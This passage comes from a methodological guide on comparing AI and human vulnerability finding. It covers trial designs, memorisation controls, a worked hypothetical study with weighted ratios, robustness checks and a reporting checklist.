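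| Crossover trial, in which each person works both with and without AI | How much AI adds to what the same person finds | Lessons from one period affect the next |
| Planted bugs | The share of a known total that each searcher finds | Planted bugs may be easier or harder than natural ones |
| Old code with bugs disclosed later | How many bugs each searcher finds that others eventually found | The model may have learned the answers in training |
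| Frozen current code, followed for future finds | The same, for bugs that nobody had disclosed when the model was trained | Results take months, and later finders may use AI |

Of these designs, only random assignment with an untouched group of targets can separate attention from skill. Bugs that outsiders report in the untouched programs show what people find under existing incentives, and the paid searches show what they find with the AI's budget. Results from the untouched group could be misleading if hunters avoid programs that the AI has searched, as Mosk estimates they did during Project Glasswing. The evaluator can reduce this problem by not announcing which programs are in which group.

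In a crossover trial, each person searches both with and without AI, mainly so that differences in ability largely cancel out. The two periods must use different targets, because people remember code they have already searched. The main problem is that people who use AI first carry what they learned into the period without it. Suppose people find 6 bugs without AI and 9 with it, but those who had AI first copy its methods and then find 7 without it. If half the participants start with AI, the average without AI rises to 6.5, and the estimated gain falls from 3 bugs to 2.5.

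Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* and found that only about 3% included this carryover in their statistical analysis. *Helpful or Harmful* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned crossover trial in which people repair vulnerabilities with and without a language model. Such a trial measures how much AI helps people, so an AI system working alone would need a separate test.

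An evaluator who plants bugs knows exactly how many there are to find, and newly written ones can't be in the training data. The DARPA contest used 63, mostly handmade. But a high score on planted bugs doesn't show what the AI added, because ordinary fuzzers may find many of the same bugs. Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran fuzzers without a language model on the same programs under laboratory conditions and found 34 of the 63. These included 30 of the 40 bugs in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, so the mix of languages would also affect any comparison.

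Old code gives the evaluator naturally occurring bugs and a record of later repairs to check findings against. Nosco and colleagues used a four-year-old version of OpenWrt for this reason. But a language model may have been trained on descriptions of those repairs. In *Discovery or Memorization*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised real programs by changing their names, web addresses and other identifying details. On 20 of the bugs, agents succeeded in 21% of attempts with the disguise and 41% without it.

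Memorised answers don't explain all of this near-doubling, because recognising the program can also help a searcher legitimately. Human experts, too, use what they know about a product's design and past flaws. In one undisguised test, an agent wrote that it was considering known vulnerabilities in the program but could only give a placeholder for the CVE number. The safest approach is to use bugs disclosed after the model's training ended, disguise the programs where possible and block internet access. The people in the trial shouldn't be able to look up the answers either.

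The evaluator can avoid memorisation altogether by using current code. The evaluator saves a copy, has people and AI search it, and waits to see what others find. However, the evaluator has to report serious bugs promptly, and once vendors fix them, nobody else can find them in the current version. Later finds will then mostly be bugs that both searches missed. The evaluator could recover some of the lost information by asking vendors to record duplicate reports while they prepare each fix.

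### A worked study

In a hypothetical study, an evaluator draws 10 programs from each of three groups. People and an AI system search separate copies of all 30 programs at equal cost, including the cost of checking reports.

| Prior search | Bugs people found | Bugs AI found | AI's lead | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 15 | 3 | 1.25 (0.55 to 2.9) |
| Medium | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 (0.48 to 5.1) |
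| High | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 (0.54 to 30) |

The AI found more bugs than people did in every group. Its lead was nearly constant, at 3 or 4 bugs per ten programs, but the ratio of AI to human finds rose with prior search, mainly because people found fewer bugs. If the AI did well only in neglected code, we would expect that ratio to fall. The evaluator should report both the difference and the ratio.

The intervals are too wide to show that the AI was better in any group. They assume that bugs turn up independently, and would be wider if a few programs contained most of the bugs. Counts this small are common. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that many fuzzers find no bugs in an experiment and that totals normally stay in single digits. If the evaluator had used 50 heavily searched programs instead of 10 and bugs had turned up at the same rates, people would have found 10 and the AI 30,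 giving an interval of 1.4 to 6.9. An evaluator who wants to know how AI performs on well-searched code should therefore draw extra targets from that group, then correct for the oversampling when calculating an overall result.

To get an overall result, the evaluator weights each group by its share of the code that the decision concerns. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 programs, of which 80% have had little prior search, 15% a medium amount and 5% a lot. Scaling up the study's results gives:

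- People: (800 × 1.2) + (150 × 0.6) + (50 × 0.2) = 1,060 bugs
- AI: (800 × 1.5) + (150 × 0.9) + (50 × 0.6) = 1,365 bugs
- Ratio: 1,365 ÷ 1,060, or about 1.29

The vendor should use 1.29 rather than 1.38, the average of the three ratios with the same weights, because 1.38 isn't the ratio between any two totals.

If the weights were reversed, so that 80% of the programs had been heavily searched, people would find 310 bugs and the AI would find 690. The AI's total would fall by half, but the ratio of AI finds to human finds would rise to 2.2.

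| Share of programs with low, medium and high prior search | People | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 1,060 | 1,365 | 1.29 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 310 | 690 | 2.23 |

A company that wants an impressive total should therefore search neglected code, even though its system has the smallest advantage over people there. The threefold ratio on heavily searched code barely affects the overall figure, because the AI found only 30 of its 1,365 bugs in that code.

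### How far the conclusion moves

The evaluator should then repeat the calculation under other reasonable choices. The counts below are also invented, and each list orders the groups by prior search: low, medium, high. The overall ratio uses the 80%, 15% and 5% weights.

| Change to the study | People | AI | Ratios by group | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 2 | 15, 9, 6 | 1.25, 1.5, 3 | 1.29 |
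| Part of people's fee becomes a bonus for each bug | 15, 8, 3 | 15, 9, 6 | 1, 1.13, 2 | 1.02 |
| People get the AI's debugging tools | 13, 8, 4 | 15, 9, 6 | 1.15, 1.13, 1.5 | 1.16 |
| Only high- and critical-severity bugs count | 5, 2, 1 | 7, 5, 4 | 1.4, 2.5, 4 | 1.51 |
| Stricter judges reject some of the AI's reports | 12, 6, 2 | 12, 7, 5 | 1, 1.17, 2.5 | 1.03 |
| Repeated copies of one mistake count once | 11, 6, 2 | 11, 8, 6 | 1, 1.33, 3 | 1.05 |

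In this example, the AI's overall lead nearly disappears if people receive a bonus or if the judges are stricter. With both changes, people would find more bugs than the AI, and the overall ratio would be 0.82. In heavily searched code, the AI stays ahead in every row, but that result depends on very few bugs.

A bonus and better tools change how people search, so the evaluator can learn their effects only by trying them, for example in a small pilot. The evaluator can check severity, precision and duplicate rules afterwards by recounting the same reports. It's best to list these checks in the published plan, because someone who tries enough definitions after seeing the results will usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

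When a pilot is impossible, an evaluator can report a break-even figure, which is how many more bugs people would need to find to match the AI. They would need to find 29% more overall, but three times as many in heavily searched code. If the people in the trial earned well below the market rate, it is easy to believe that paying them the market rate would lead them to find 29% more bugs, but not that it would triple the number.

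### When a human trial is too expensive

If the evaluator can't afford to have people search all 30 programs, people could search a random few from each group. That would give a wide interval, but it might still rule out the claim that people would have found nothing.

Even without a human trial, the evaluator can calculate how productive people would have to be to match the AI, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI's Linux search. If a vendor's records show that its own experts find far fewer bugs per researcher-month than that in similar code, the AI was probably cheaper.

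Public records can sometimes replace an experiment, as in Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access to Mythos Preview. Vendors reserve a CVE identifier once they have accepted a report or confirmed a flaw, so the reservation date is closer to discovery than the publication date is. Mosk also separates the types of flaw that AI systems most often find, such as memory errors. If access to a model increased the number of flaws found, the increase should be largest for these types.

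Weaker evidence can still support useful claims if they are worded to match it:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed new bugs and the full cost of the search | The AI found this many real bugs at this cost | The AI searches better than people |
| New bugs in code that experts had demonstrably examined | The AI found bugs that those experts missed | The experts would have missed them with more time |
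| AI and fuzzers on the same code and budget | The AI found more than fuzzing did | The AI found more than skilled people would have |
| Firms with early and late access to a model | Access to the model changed how many bugs came to light | AI as a whole caused the change |
| A break-even calculation | The AI was cheaper unless people could find more than a stated number | The AI was cheaper whatever people could have found |

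*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities in chemistry and biology, and says it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. When a test has no human baseline, the standard asks developers to explain why and to offer another point of comparison.

### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find these items in any report that compares AI bug finding with human work:

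- **Decision and baseline:** what the result is for, and what the AI is being compared with
- **Targets:** how the evaluator chose them, the exact versions, and the evidence of prior search for each group
- **People:** how many took part, how the evaluator recruited them, their experience and pay, and how many refused or dropped out
- **AI system:** the model, its tools, the number of runs, the date its training data ends, and any human help
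- **Effort:** hours, model usage and money for each side, including preparation, failed runs and checking
- **Rules:** what counted as a valid bug, how judges merged duplicates, and whether they knew who had found each bug
- **Results:** valid, invalid and duplicate reports by group and severity, with intervals, and the number of bugs that both sides found
- **Robustness:** the result under other pay, tools and counting rules, and any departures from the published plan

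The evaluator should include the targets, the people, the budget and the uncertainty in the main claim. For the invented study, the claim could be: "In 30 programs, the AI found 30 valid bugs and professional hunters with the same budget found 20, a ratio of 1.5 with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.8. The study was too small to show which was better."
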